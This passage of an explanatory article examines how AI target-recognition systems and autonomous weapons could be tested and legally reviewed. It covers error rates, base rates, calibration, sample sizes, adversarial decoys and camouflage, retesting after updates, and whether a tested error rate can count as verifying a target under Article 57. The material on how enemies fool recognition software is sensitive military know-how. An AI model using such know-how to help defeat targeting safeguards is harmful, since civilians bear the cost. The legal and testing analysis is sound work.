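The two camps also disagree about what to do while evidence is lacking. Heller thinks states should continue developing the weapons, whereas Human Rights Watch would stop their use for targeting until safeguards exist. Shoker and Dorsey would require states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. They note that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the 2026 war. That figure is a reason to doubt claims of precision, but it does not show whether human analysts working without AI would have caused more deaths or fewer. A moratorium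 would send armed forces back to those analysts, so its effect on civilians depends on that comparison, which nobody has yet made in public.

### What states and the ICRC have written down

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible new instrument. The drafts that led to its June 2026 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. They did not set an error rate or require a weapon to do as well as a soldier. American policy likewise calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without giving a figure. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference extended the group's work to 2028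 and left open whether any instrument will be legally binding.

The ICRC's proposals also set no minimum accuracy. The ICRC points out that existing law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a military target, but it does not define "reliably" numerically. It wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only under the supervision of people who can switch them off. It also asks for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

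These proposals would produce very different results from a performance benchmark. The ICRC's treaty would ban an anti-personnel weapon even if it recognised fighters better than any soldier could. It might allow a mediocre radar-hunting weapon in an empty stretch of sea, where its mistakes would endanger few civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher also note that false alarms do no harm to civilians where there are none, but they use this to defend the use of weak systems in such places, while the ICRC would confine all autonomous weapons to them.

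### The human yardstick for self-driving vehicles

Unlike the weapons drafts, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark based on human performance. It requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

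The standard of the careful and competent driver comes from British law on careless driving, which measures a motorist against what such a driver would have done. It is higher than the standard of average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It resembles the reasonable commander standard because a court judges the motorist on what a careful and competent driver could have been expected to notice, as well as on what the motorist actually knew.

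Engineers have quantified how this imagined person would drive. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, and requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Guidance attached to the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver. When another vehicle starts to cut in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, a deceleration of about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

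If a lorry pulls into the lane of a car travelling 36 kilometres an hour faster, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second. The model driver uses up 11.5 metres of the gap before starting to brake and another 9.5 metres while slowing to the lorry's speed, for a total of 21. If the lorry cuts in 30 metres ahead, the driver would avoid it, so the system should too. If it cuts in 10 metres ahead, even a competent driver could not prevent the collision by braking. By repeating the calculation for other speeds and distances, testers can separate the collisions a system should prevent from those it could not be expected to.

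European Union rules from 2022 on fully automated vehicles add a statistical measure, an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for putting such vehicles on the market. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would accumulate that many hours in 100 days. The measure lets regulators examine how many people a system kills overall as well as how it handles particular situations.

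That fleet would also encounter vehicles cutting in every day, so its operator would soon have a large record of successes, collisions and near misses. By contrast, an AI decision system may propose a few hundred targets in one war, then face different vehicles, terrain and weather in the next. A road collision normally leaves a damaged car, a police report and an insurance claim, but a force that bombs a house from the air may never find out who was inside.

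Other road users also want to avoid a collision, but an enemy wants the system to fail and will change its behaviour after learning what the software looks for. If a system recognises launchers by their long loads, crews can shorten the outline with a false cab or park among hay lorries. A good score from last month may then be of little use in predicting next month's performance.

Drivers and regulators also agree that every collision is a bad result, and a driver who is unsure can usually slow down. In targeting, a strike that kills civilians may be lawful, and a commander who holds fire may allow a launcher to kill people elsewhere. A driving benchmark can therefore treat caution as safe in most situations, but a targeting benchmark also has to account for the harm caused by failing to strike.

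A weapons reviewer could still borrow part of the method for objects whose status is clear. Experienced crews would review scenes that vary in distance, light and camouflage, and identify those in which a competent crew should recognise a civilian vehicle. The system would have to recognise the vehicle in all of those scenes. Wrongly flagging a school bus on an open road in daylight, for example, would count as a failure however low the system's overall error rate was.

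## Testing a system against the chosen level

The hypothetical AI decision system flags 95% of rocket launchers and 1% of civilian lorries, compared with the crew's 90% and 2%, so it performs better on both. A weapons reviewer would first check the tests behind those percentages, because a test that is too small, too easy or held in the wrong place can make a poor system look good. To avoid this, the reviewer can write down the task and where a force may use the system, build test cases that include civilians who look like targets, set the pass mark, run the test, and repeat it after every update.

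### What the rules require of a reviewer

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review can therefore approve a system for one setting and rule it out in another. The article does not specify how to test a weapon or how accurate it must be, so each state must work out its own procedure.

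Article 36 does not bind the United States, but American policy also requires a legal review. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (2023), requires a preliminary review before formal development of an autonomous weapon and a full one before troops receive it. Three senior officials must also approve the weapon at both stages. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this approval, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 extended existing statutory provisions on the notification of waivers to cover legal reviews.

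The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so someone must decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

The January 2023 text may be revised. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. A reviewer should check which version is in force before relying on it.

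Article 36 binds Britain and Australia. Britain's Ministry of Defence also has an internal policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), and Australia's Department of Defence issued an AI policy in March 2026. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, compares their wording. The November 2024 version of JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Australian policy requires lawfulness, including an Article 36 review, as well as adherence to values-based principles and "proportionate controls". According to the article, Australia has not yet turned these principles into an operating standard. Testers cannot measure "appropriate" or "proportionate" directly, so a reviewer has to translate each word into something specific, such as how many seconds an operator will have to check each flag.

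Decision-support systems can fall outside the American rules. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". Yet software such as Maven may influence far more attacks than any single drone. CSIS wants the revised directive to cover software that can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention, but that definition could still exclude software that needs a person to approve every proposal. Reviewers should run the same tests on decision-support systems as on autonomous weapons, because a wrongly flagged lorry is in danger whether a drone or an officer acts on the flag.

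### Stating the task

A requirement to "identify enemy vehicles" is too broad to test. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists broad, incomplete or untestable requirements as a common difficulty with autonomous systems. For the running example, a reviewer might instead write that the system will flag two named types of rocket launcher from a drone flying 1,000 to 3,000 metres up, over open farmland, in daylight and without snow. Testers would then know which images to collect, and commanders would know where the approval ends.

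The statement should also give the expected base rate, here 20 launchers in 1,000 vehicles, and explain what people will do with the flags. If the British condition of appropriate oversight means a crew will check every flag, the reviewer needs to know how many flags the crew will receive per hour.

The Department of Defense's directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. Testers can check this by cutting the radio link, delaying the launch or driving the target out of the area.

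How the reviewer words the task can also affect whether the use is lawful. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study based partly on a workshop of 27 legal experts, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report disagreement about whether "specific", for autonomous weapons, can refer to a class of targets or must refer to one particular target. An approval to attack any launcher of a named type in a valley satisfies only the first reading, and testing cannot settle which reading is correct.

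Bruun and colleagues found apparent agreement that users must know something about how a system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. The reviewer should therefore give commanders a list of the system's known failures when approving it.

### Civilians who look like targets

Testers need two separate collections of vehicles. One is a random sample of the traffic the system will meet, which shows how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. The other contains civilian vehicles that resemble launchers, such as fire engines with ladders, mobile cranes, and lorries carrying pipes or logs.

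The second collection should also include people and objects with special protection, such as ambulances. In 2018, Australian researchers proposed that autonomous weapons should at least learn to avoid protected objects and respond to surrender signals, an idea they called "minimally-just autonomy". The test should therefore include a launcher whose crew is waving a white flag. The launcher is a military object, but the law protects people who are surrendering.

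Combining the two collections would hide what each one shows. Suppose one civilian lorry in 200 carries hay, and the system flags every hay lorry but no other civilian vehicle. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, below a limit of 1%. A random sample of 299 lorries has a 22% chance of containing no hay lorries, and the system would then raise no false alarms. A separate test of hay lorries would expose the fault immediately. If a system made no errors on 59 hay lorries, that would show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly flags fewer than 5% of them.

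The engineers who built the system should not see either collection before the test. If they do, they can adjust the software until it handles those vehicles, and the score will no longer show how well it handles others.

### Fixing the pass mark

The simplest benchmark is to do better than the crew. In the running example, the system flags 19 of the 20 launchers and about 10 of the 980 lorries, so 66% of its flags are right. The crew flags 18 launchers and about 20 lorries, so 48% of its flags are right. The system beats the crew, but about a third of the vehicles it flags are civilian, so an autonomous weapon that fired at every flagged vehicle would attack about ten civilian lorries along with the 19 launchers.

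This happens because civilian lorries outnumber launchers by 49 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of launchers that the system flags and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With a base rate of 2%, the result is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or 66%. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 vehicles with different numbers of launchers among them. The counts are rounded averages.

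| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | System flags | Share of system's flags that are right | Crew flags | Share of crew's flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 475 launchers, 5 lorries | 99% | 450 launchers, 10 lorries | 98% |
| 20 | 19 launchers, 10 lorries | 66% | 18 launchers, 20 lorries | 48% |
| 1 | 1 launcher, 10 lorries | 9% | 1 launcher, 20 lorries | 4% |

The software is the same in every row, so it would meet a pass mark based only on error rates both at a depot and on a motorway with a single launcher, where about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

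A reviewer can instead start from the share of flags that should be right and work back to a false-alarm limit. Suppose the force wants that share to be 95% in the district with 20 launchers. A system that flags 19 of them may then flag only one of the 980 lorries, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or a tenth of the present rate. The calculation shows how far the system is from the goal, but not whether any such share could satisfy the duty to verify a target. Directive 3000.09 supports stricter limits for more dangerous uses, because it requires testing standards that match the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

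The reviewer should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, since it is easy to decide afterwards that ten false alarms are acceptable. For this system, the mark could require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, at least as many launchers flagged as by the crew, and no flags on school buses or marked ambulances in clear daylight. The pass mark should also state how many attempts the manufacturer gets. If the false-alarm limit is 1% and a manufacturer submits ten versions with a true rate of exactly 1%, each version has a 5% chance of passing a test designed for 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

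### How many vehicles a test needs

If a system examines 50 civilian lorries and flags none, its true error rate could still be high. A system that wrongly flags 5% of civilian lorries would flag none of 50 about 8% of the time.

If a system's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it examines *n* lorries without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, testers set *p* to that limit and find the smallest *n* that makes this chance 5% or less.

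| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Lorries needed without a single error |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.04%, equal to two independent crews | 7,488 |

The number of lorries needed is roughly three divided by the failure-rate limit. By the exact calculation, the Swedish drone's single success in January 2026 rules out only a failure rate above 95%.

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would get through 299 lorries without an error only 22% of the time. The reviewer can allow one error if the test has 473 lorries, or two if it has 628, but must choose which test to use in advance. Testers who plan to stop at 299 lorries but go on to 473 if they see one error raise the chance of passing a system with a true error rate of 1% from 5% to nearly 8%.

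Comparing the system with the crew takes many more lorries, because the results of both vary by chance. To tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 2% rate, each side must examine about 2,300 lorries. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding one if the two sides are equally good. The 980 lorries in the running example are too few. If the system flags 10 and the crew 20, two equally good sides would still show a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Showing both sides the same lorries can reduce the number needed if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the best case, where the crew also makes every mistake the system makes, about 800 would be enough.

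The launchers are an even bigger problem, because there are only 20 of them. Flagging 19 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 75% to almost 100%, and flagging 18 is consistent with a rate from 68% to 99%. Distinguishing a system that finds 95% of launchers from a crew that finds 90% would require testing each on about 435 launchers. A reviewer can't conclude from only 20 that the system misses fewer than the crew.

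All these figures assume that each test uses a different vehicle. Fifty photographs each of 46 lorries make 2,300 images, but the system will tend to get photographs of the same lorry right or wrong together. If the correlation between those errors is only 0.2, the 2,300 images give about as much information as single photographs of 213 different lorries.

Each condition of use needs its own test result. Suppose a system raises no false alarms on 900 lorries by day but nine on 100 lorries at dusk. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.9%, but its rate at dusk is 9%. Approving the system for day and dusk in farmland, villages and desert would require results for six conditions. With a limit of 1% in each, the system would have to examine 299 lorries per condition without a false alarm, or 1,794 in total.

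### What a score of 0.94 means

Many systems give each flag a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the scenario that opens the article on The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has proposed with a confidence of 0.94. The score looks like a 94% chance that the target is correct, but software can produce a score of 0.94 even when the actual chance is different.

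A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 94% of the vehicles given a score of about 0.94 should be launchers. To check this, testers collect flags on vehicles whose identity they know, group the flags by score, and count the launchers in each group.

| Score | Flags in the group | Launchers among them | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
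| About 0.85 | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| About 0.94 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The first group is well calibrated, but the system is overconfident about the others. If the true rate were 94%, a sample of 500 flags would normally give a result between 92% and 96%, so a result of 80% is a real fault. Engineers often summarise calibration as the average gap between score and result, weighted by the number of flags. Here that average is about nine percentage points, which hides the 14-point gap among the highest-scoring flags, the ones commanders are most likely to act on.

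Engineers can correct the scores by relabelling 0.94 as 0.80 and checking the new labels on vehicles not used to make the correction. The corrected scores match the actual share of launchers more closely, but the system is no better at telling launchers from lorries. A system that gave all 1,000 vehicles in the running example a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2% of them are launchers, but it would be useless for finding them.

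Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrated the scores on traffic in which half the vehicles were launchers, so that a score of 0.94 meant odds of 94 to 6 that the vehicle was a launcher. In the district with 20 launchers and 980 lorries, there are 49 lorries for every launcher, so the same score means odds of 94 to 294, or a chance of about 24%, even if the vehicles look exactly the same. The commander in the scenario would need to know where the ally had checked the scores, and how common real targets were there, before giving 0.94 any weight.

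### What breaks a pass

A good result can become out of date when the surroundings change, even if the software does not. The system that flags only hay lorries has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% when one lorry in 200 carries hay. If one in 20 does at harvest time, the rate rises to 5%. The system would then wrongly flag 49 of 980 lorries, and if it still found 19 launchers, only 28% of its flags would be right.

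Terrain and weather can also reduce a system's performance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software was half as good at recognising tanks in snow. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions a system learned from. Even varied training may not prevent it. In their example, developers train a weapon on many climates but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe, and the adjustments make it worse in the tropics. This is an illustration, not a measured result, but it gives a reviewer good reason to refuse approval for any terrain that testers haven't covered. The Department of Defense also warns in its guidebook that systems with opaque AI components have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

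An enemy will also try to cause failures. Suppose launcher crews cover their vehicles with hay, and the system's detection rate falls from 95% to 40%. It now finds 8 of the 20 launchers but still flags about 10 lorries, so the share of its flags that are correct drops from 66% to 45%, although the false-alarm rate has not changed. Decoys also lower this share. If the enemy parks 30 inflatable launchers in the district and the system flags them as readily as real ones, only a third of its flags will be correct. A decoy beside a house may also draw an attack that kills the people inside.

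The Department of Defense's directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding the system false signals) among the causes of failure, and requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To meet that requirement, testers could give a separate team a copy of the system and several weeks to learn how to fool it. The reviewer would then base any approval on how the system performed against that team.

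Errors that every copy of a system shares are harder to notice, because testing many copies may make the test look larger than it is. If 50 copies examine the same images of 299 lorries, they produce 14,950 results but still cover only 299 lorries. Testers need only one copy to measure the software, but the harm from any fault they overlook grows with the number of copies in use. If the drones met 10,000 lorries a day, the hay-lorry system would wrongly flag 50 of them.

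After each test, reviewers should therefore look at what the wrongly flagged vehicles have in common. If all ten are lorries with long loads, reviewers can forbid using the system on farm roads until engineers correct the fault, or require a crew to examine every long load.

### Testing again after an update

A software update can remove one fault and introduce another without changing the false-alarm rate. For example, a new version may stop flagging hay lorries but start flagging an equal number of fire engines. Testers should run the old and new versions on the same vehicles and examine every vehicle for which the results differ.

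The Department of Defense's directive requires new testing when a system changes after its first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. The directive does not give a measure for "substantially", and a small change to an AI model's code or training data can alter its answers on many images. A reviewer could set a limit in advance on how often the old and new versions may disagree, such as on 1% of test vehicles, above which the force must treat the new version as a new system.

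Australian policy commits the department to an Article 36 review at acquisition, but the article on The Cove describes it as an open question whether decision-support software needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The article proposes that the department publish a rule on what triggers a new review. Without such a rule, a force could keep relying on a review of software it no longer uses.

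The problem is greater when a company controls the model. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. They point out that the developers' safety tests do not cover international law or military decision support. A force that buys such a model should require the company to announce every change and keep the approved version available until testing is complete. The Cove's article suggests a procedure in which the operator reads out the model's identifier along with its confidence score. A commander could then check whether it is the version that passed.

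If a manufacturer updates the system every month and the false-alarm limit is 1%, testers will need 299 new lorries for each retest, or 3,588 a year, even if the system never makes an error. For a limit of 0.1%, they will need 35,940 a year. The lorries must be new each time because engineers will have studied the earlier failures. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and these can quickly find gross faults in a new version. However, simulated traffic includes only the vehicles that its designers thought of, so a reviewer should still require real ones for the final result.

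A system can need retesting even if it has not been updated. The directive also requires a force to monitor changes in the environment, the incoming data and the way it uses the system. One simple check is to track how many vehicles the system flags, which can be done without knowing which flags were right. In the running example, it should flag about 29 of every 1,000 vehicles. If it starts to flag 60, there may be more launchers in the district, or the system may be mistaking more lorries for them. The commander should stop relying on the flags until someone has examined a sample and found the cause.

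## Whether a known error rate can count as verifying a target

Suppose the system in the running example flags a vehicle on a farm road, in a district where 66% of its flags are right. The commander could fire, treating the flag and the tested error rate as the verification Article 57 requires, or could treat them as a reason to start verifying. Lawyers disagree about which is correct. The question matters most for distinction, because a wrong identification makes civilians themselves the target.

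### The case for relying on the rate

Armed forces already fire weapons they know will often miss. In one war crimes trial, a Croatian artillery chief said that a 130-millimetre gun firing from 26 kilometres away could land shells about 70 to 75 metres beyond or short of the target. Nobody expects gunners to know where each shell will fall. If the law tolerates a known spread of impacts, it seems odd to forbid a known rate of misidentification.

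But gunners who aim at a command post have already established that it is a command post. If stray shells kill civilians, that harm is incidental, and the rules on proportionality and precautions limit it. When a system mistakes a hay lorry for a launcher, the missile may hit exactly what its user aimed it at, and no military advantage can justify directing an attack at a civilian lorry. The two cases are more alike on Wood's reading of distinction, which treats a drone's mistakes inside an enemy command centre as incidental harm, but a lone lorry on a farm road has no lawful target around it.

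Commanders also rely on analysts and sensors whose error rates nobody has measured. It would be strange to let a commander trust an analyst with an unknown error rate but not software with a known, lower one, and a force that expected its own measurements to count against it might stop measuring. But a commander can ask the analyst what she saw, and "a launch tube" is a much better answer than "a long load". That is a reason to want software that shows the commander the image behind each flag. Knowing the error rate also matters because a force that has found a third of its system's flags wrong can't later describe a wrong flag as a surprise.

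The strongest argument for counting a known error rate as verification is that reasonable belief is itself a matter of probability. The international lawyer Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". If a system's flags are right 66% of the time, they pass the Norwegian test.

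The negotiators of Additional Protocol I also accepted that careful attackers would make mistakes. One ICRC draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military. Britain's delegation objected that this absolute duty was unrealistic, and Belgium's distinguished a duty to use the right means from a duty to achieve a result. The final text requires only what is feasible, so an attacker can verify a target properly and still be wrong. Because the duty concerns the steps taken, being right most of the time does not show that an attacker has verified a target. An attacker whose identifications are right 66% of the time still has a reason to send a drone closer if one is available.

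### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about an object and its surroundings, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a target, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed. In a planned NATO strike, different people do these tasks over days or weeks. Intelligence staff build a file, other staff check its quality, and legal advisers help decide whether the target is lawful. Just before the attack, someone must positively identify the object.

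A tested error rate helps in assessing reliability. The US Law of War Manual's first example of a feasible precaution is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target, and a false-alarm rate is useful in such a review. The rate does not help anyone decide whether a hotel full of soldiers is a lawful target. It also cannot show whether a particular vehicle is a target, because it describes how the system performed on other vehicles.

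Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object, not its class. In his example, the status of rocket launchers as a class does not show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry. He relies partly on the treaty's wording, "the objectives to be attacked", and partly on its history, since a 1958 ICRC draft already required attackers to make sure that their objectives were "duly identified".

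Court decisions support him. When the ICTY tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the place, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo after Galić, the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. This was in effect a base-rate argument that if most of what is in a zone is military, whatever a shell hits there is probably military too. The appeal judges rejected it and required a separate assessment of each incident.

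The duty to verify a target also continues until the attack. Under Denmark's and Norway's manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not complete verification. If the attackers lose sight of the person, Norway requires them to identify the person again. An error rate measured months earlier cannot replace that last check, although a system with a low error rate might carry it out.

### Before launch or after it

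The ICRC would let machines do some technical tasks, but not decide whether an object is a military objective. Since nobody intervenes after switching on an autonomous weapon, people must decide this beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each of the weapon's strikes as an attack that began at activation. It compares this to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mines. The user must judge every possible strike in advance and allow for foreseeable changes, which the ICRC concedes is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

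Sari replies that nobody can complete verification at activation, because there is not yet a particular object to verify. He argues that people can settle the legal category in advance, but the duty to verify is not met until the weapon has found and identified its target. He illustrates this division of work with two weapons, one modelled on the Harpy, which searches for radars, and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. A pilot normally assigns the SPICE-250 a target, but Sari imagines it searching an area for several kinds of vehicle.

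| Part of verification | Radar hunter | Vehicle hunter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | The weapon listens for radar signals in an area people chose | The weapon searches an area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares each signal with a stored library, to a level of certainty people set | The weapon compares each vehicle with features it has learned, to a level of certainty people set |
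| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can change its own target profiles |
| Singling out the target | The weapon, as it attacks | The weapon, which must also keep track of the chosen vehicle until it strikes |

Sari then argues that if people must make every legal assessment, and nobody can make the last one before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not believe that, since it would allow some of these weapons under restrictions. Sari concludes that the ICRC should give up the claim that people can never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

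Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the conclusion that the ICRC avoids. In a 2016 chapter, *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*, they argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires. They borrow the idea from administrative law, which requires officials with power over people to consider each case individually. An official who rejects every applicant below a certain score without reading the applications has neglected that duty, even if the score is an excellent predictor. An autonomous weapon likewise applies choices that its programmers made before anyone knew the circumstances. If Lieblich and Benvenisti are right, no error rate would make the weapon lawful, because nobody has considered the particular target.

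Their argument is hard to confine to autonomous weapons. Anti-tank mines also act on a decision made earlier, and states have restricted them without treating them all as unlawful. Most governments in the UN talks want to regulate autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if existing law prohibited them all. The argument is much more convincing for attacks on people, where the facts that call for discretion can change while the weapon is in the air.

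The ICRC's position can survive Sari's objection only where everything the weapon could hit is a valid target. If a navy has established that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, the user knows before launch that anything the weapon hits will be a warship, though not which one. The ICRC's limits on area, time and type of target are ways of creating such places. Sari's account fits better in a district where 20 launchers share the roads with 980 lorries, because nobody can know in advance that the weapon will hit a launcher, so something has to examine each vehicle.

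Sari argues that the duty requires people to verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. He would allow a machine to carry out all four tasks only if the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh any gain in civilian protection, and if the machine can identify targets with enough certainty. A commander needs the error rate to know whether the machine meets that last condition. Even on the view most favourable to machines, then, verification consists of the machine's examination of this vehicle, and the error rate is only evidence of how reliable that examination is.

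### The gatecrasher

Courts faced a similar problem long before military AI. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known illustration in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but 499 paid, so 501 must have climbed the fence. The organisers issued no tickets. They pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission, with no evidence except these numbers.

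In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not true. The chance that this spectator climbed the fence is 50.1%, so the organisers should apparently win, but most people feel they should lose. If that probability is enough to win against one spectator, it is enough against every spectator, and the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees, 499 from people who had already paid.

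Courts have rejected such proof. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts woman said that a bus had forced her car into a parked vehicle at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough evidence for a jury to find against the company. The licence made the company the most likely owner, but a private or chartered bus could also have used the street.

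One explanation legal scholars give for this resistance is that the evidence does not depend on what the defendant did. The rodeo's figures would be the same if this spectator had paid. Another is that such proof gives people no reason to behave well, since a spectator who pays is as likely to be sued as one who does not. Similarly, in war, if an attacker fires at vehicles because most in the area are military, a farmer gains no protection by driving an obviously civilian lorry.

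Courts accept some statistical evidence, such as DNA evidence, which usually comes with an estimate of how rarely an unrelated person would match. That estimate is a statistic about other people, but it helps a jury interpret a trace from the crime scene and a sample from this defendant, because a match would be very unlikely if someone else had left the trace.

### What a sensor reading adds

In the running example, each vehicle has a 2% chance of being a launcher before the system examines it. That figure is like the rodeo's because it applies equally to every vehicle on the road. A flag is more like a DNA match, because a civilian lorry would probably not have received one. The system is 95 times as likely to flag a launcher as a civilian lorry, so a flag raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher from 2% to 66%.

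Now suppose that in another district 700 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and a commander there fires at one without examining it. The chance of hitting a launcher is 70%, higher than the 66% for the flagged vehicle, but this commander has done nothing to verify the target, while the commander with the flag has at least started to. A strike with a lower chance of hitting a launcher can therefore be better verified, and a legal adviser who compared only the two percentages would prefer the wrong strike.

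The analogy with DNA is limited, though, because the 66% still depends on the base rate, so the same flag is much stronger evidence at the depot than on the motorway. A civilian driver can therefore come under greater suspicion because of the other vehicles nearby. A sensible rule would let a low base rate cast doubt on a flag, but never let a high one replace looking at the vehicle.

The error rate is also an average over other vehicles. The system that confuses hay lorries with launchers has a low average false-alarm rate, but it is wrong about every lorry that carries hay. If the drone's picture shows bales under the cover, the average no longer applies to this lorry, and a commander who relies on it ignores information about the target.

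The most serious limit is that the sensor may detect something that does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Suppose ten utility trucks leave a village, seven carrying soldiers and three carrying families. A system that recognises this type of truck perfectly will flag all ten, and seven of the flags will be right. Its camera examines each truck, but the system would flag each one whoever was inside. The 70% therefore comes entirely from the mix of passengers, which is the same problem as in the rodeo case.

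Sari draws a related distinction between his two weapons. The radar hunter detects the hostile signal that puts a radar in the target category. The vehicle hunter relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely they correlate. A reviewer can ask whether the system's reading would have been different if the object had been civilian. If it would have been the same, the system's accuracy at recognising shapes is no evidence that the target is lawful.

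### The 200-metre margin in *Gotovina*

In August 1995 Croatian forces shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac at the start of an offensive against Serb-held territory. Their commander, Ante Gotovina, had ordered them to put the towns "under artillery fire". Expert witnesses at his trial thought the order could mean shelling either military targets in the towns or the towns themselves. The trial judges tried to settle the matter by measuring where the shells had landed.

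The ICTY trial judges in the Gotovina case first identified the targets in each town that the Croatian army could have regarded as military. They then counted any shell that landed more than 200 metres from such a target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The tribunal's appeal judgment (2012) sets out the testimony on accuracy that they had heard.

| Witness | What he described | Error he gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
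| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | A 155-millimetre gun firing from 14.5 km, which he considered comparable to the Croatian 130-millimetre guns | Up to 55 metres in range and 5 metres sideways, plus 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, artillery chief of the Croatian military district | A 130-millimetre gun firing from 26 km | About 15 metres along the axis and 70 to 75 metres in distance |
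| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin with artillery experience | 130-millimetre guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 metres would be acceptable for a first shot |

None of the three gave 200 metres. The trial judges acknowledged that they lacked detailed evidence on factors such as wind, but adopted the figure as a reasonable interpretation of the evidence they had heard. In April 2011 they convicted Gotovina and the police general Mladen Markač and sentenced them to 24 and 18 years in prison, the news agency SENSE reported. Judge Alphons Orie said that the Croatian forces had "treated the towns themselves as targets for artillery fire", according to IWPR, which reports on war crimes trials.

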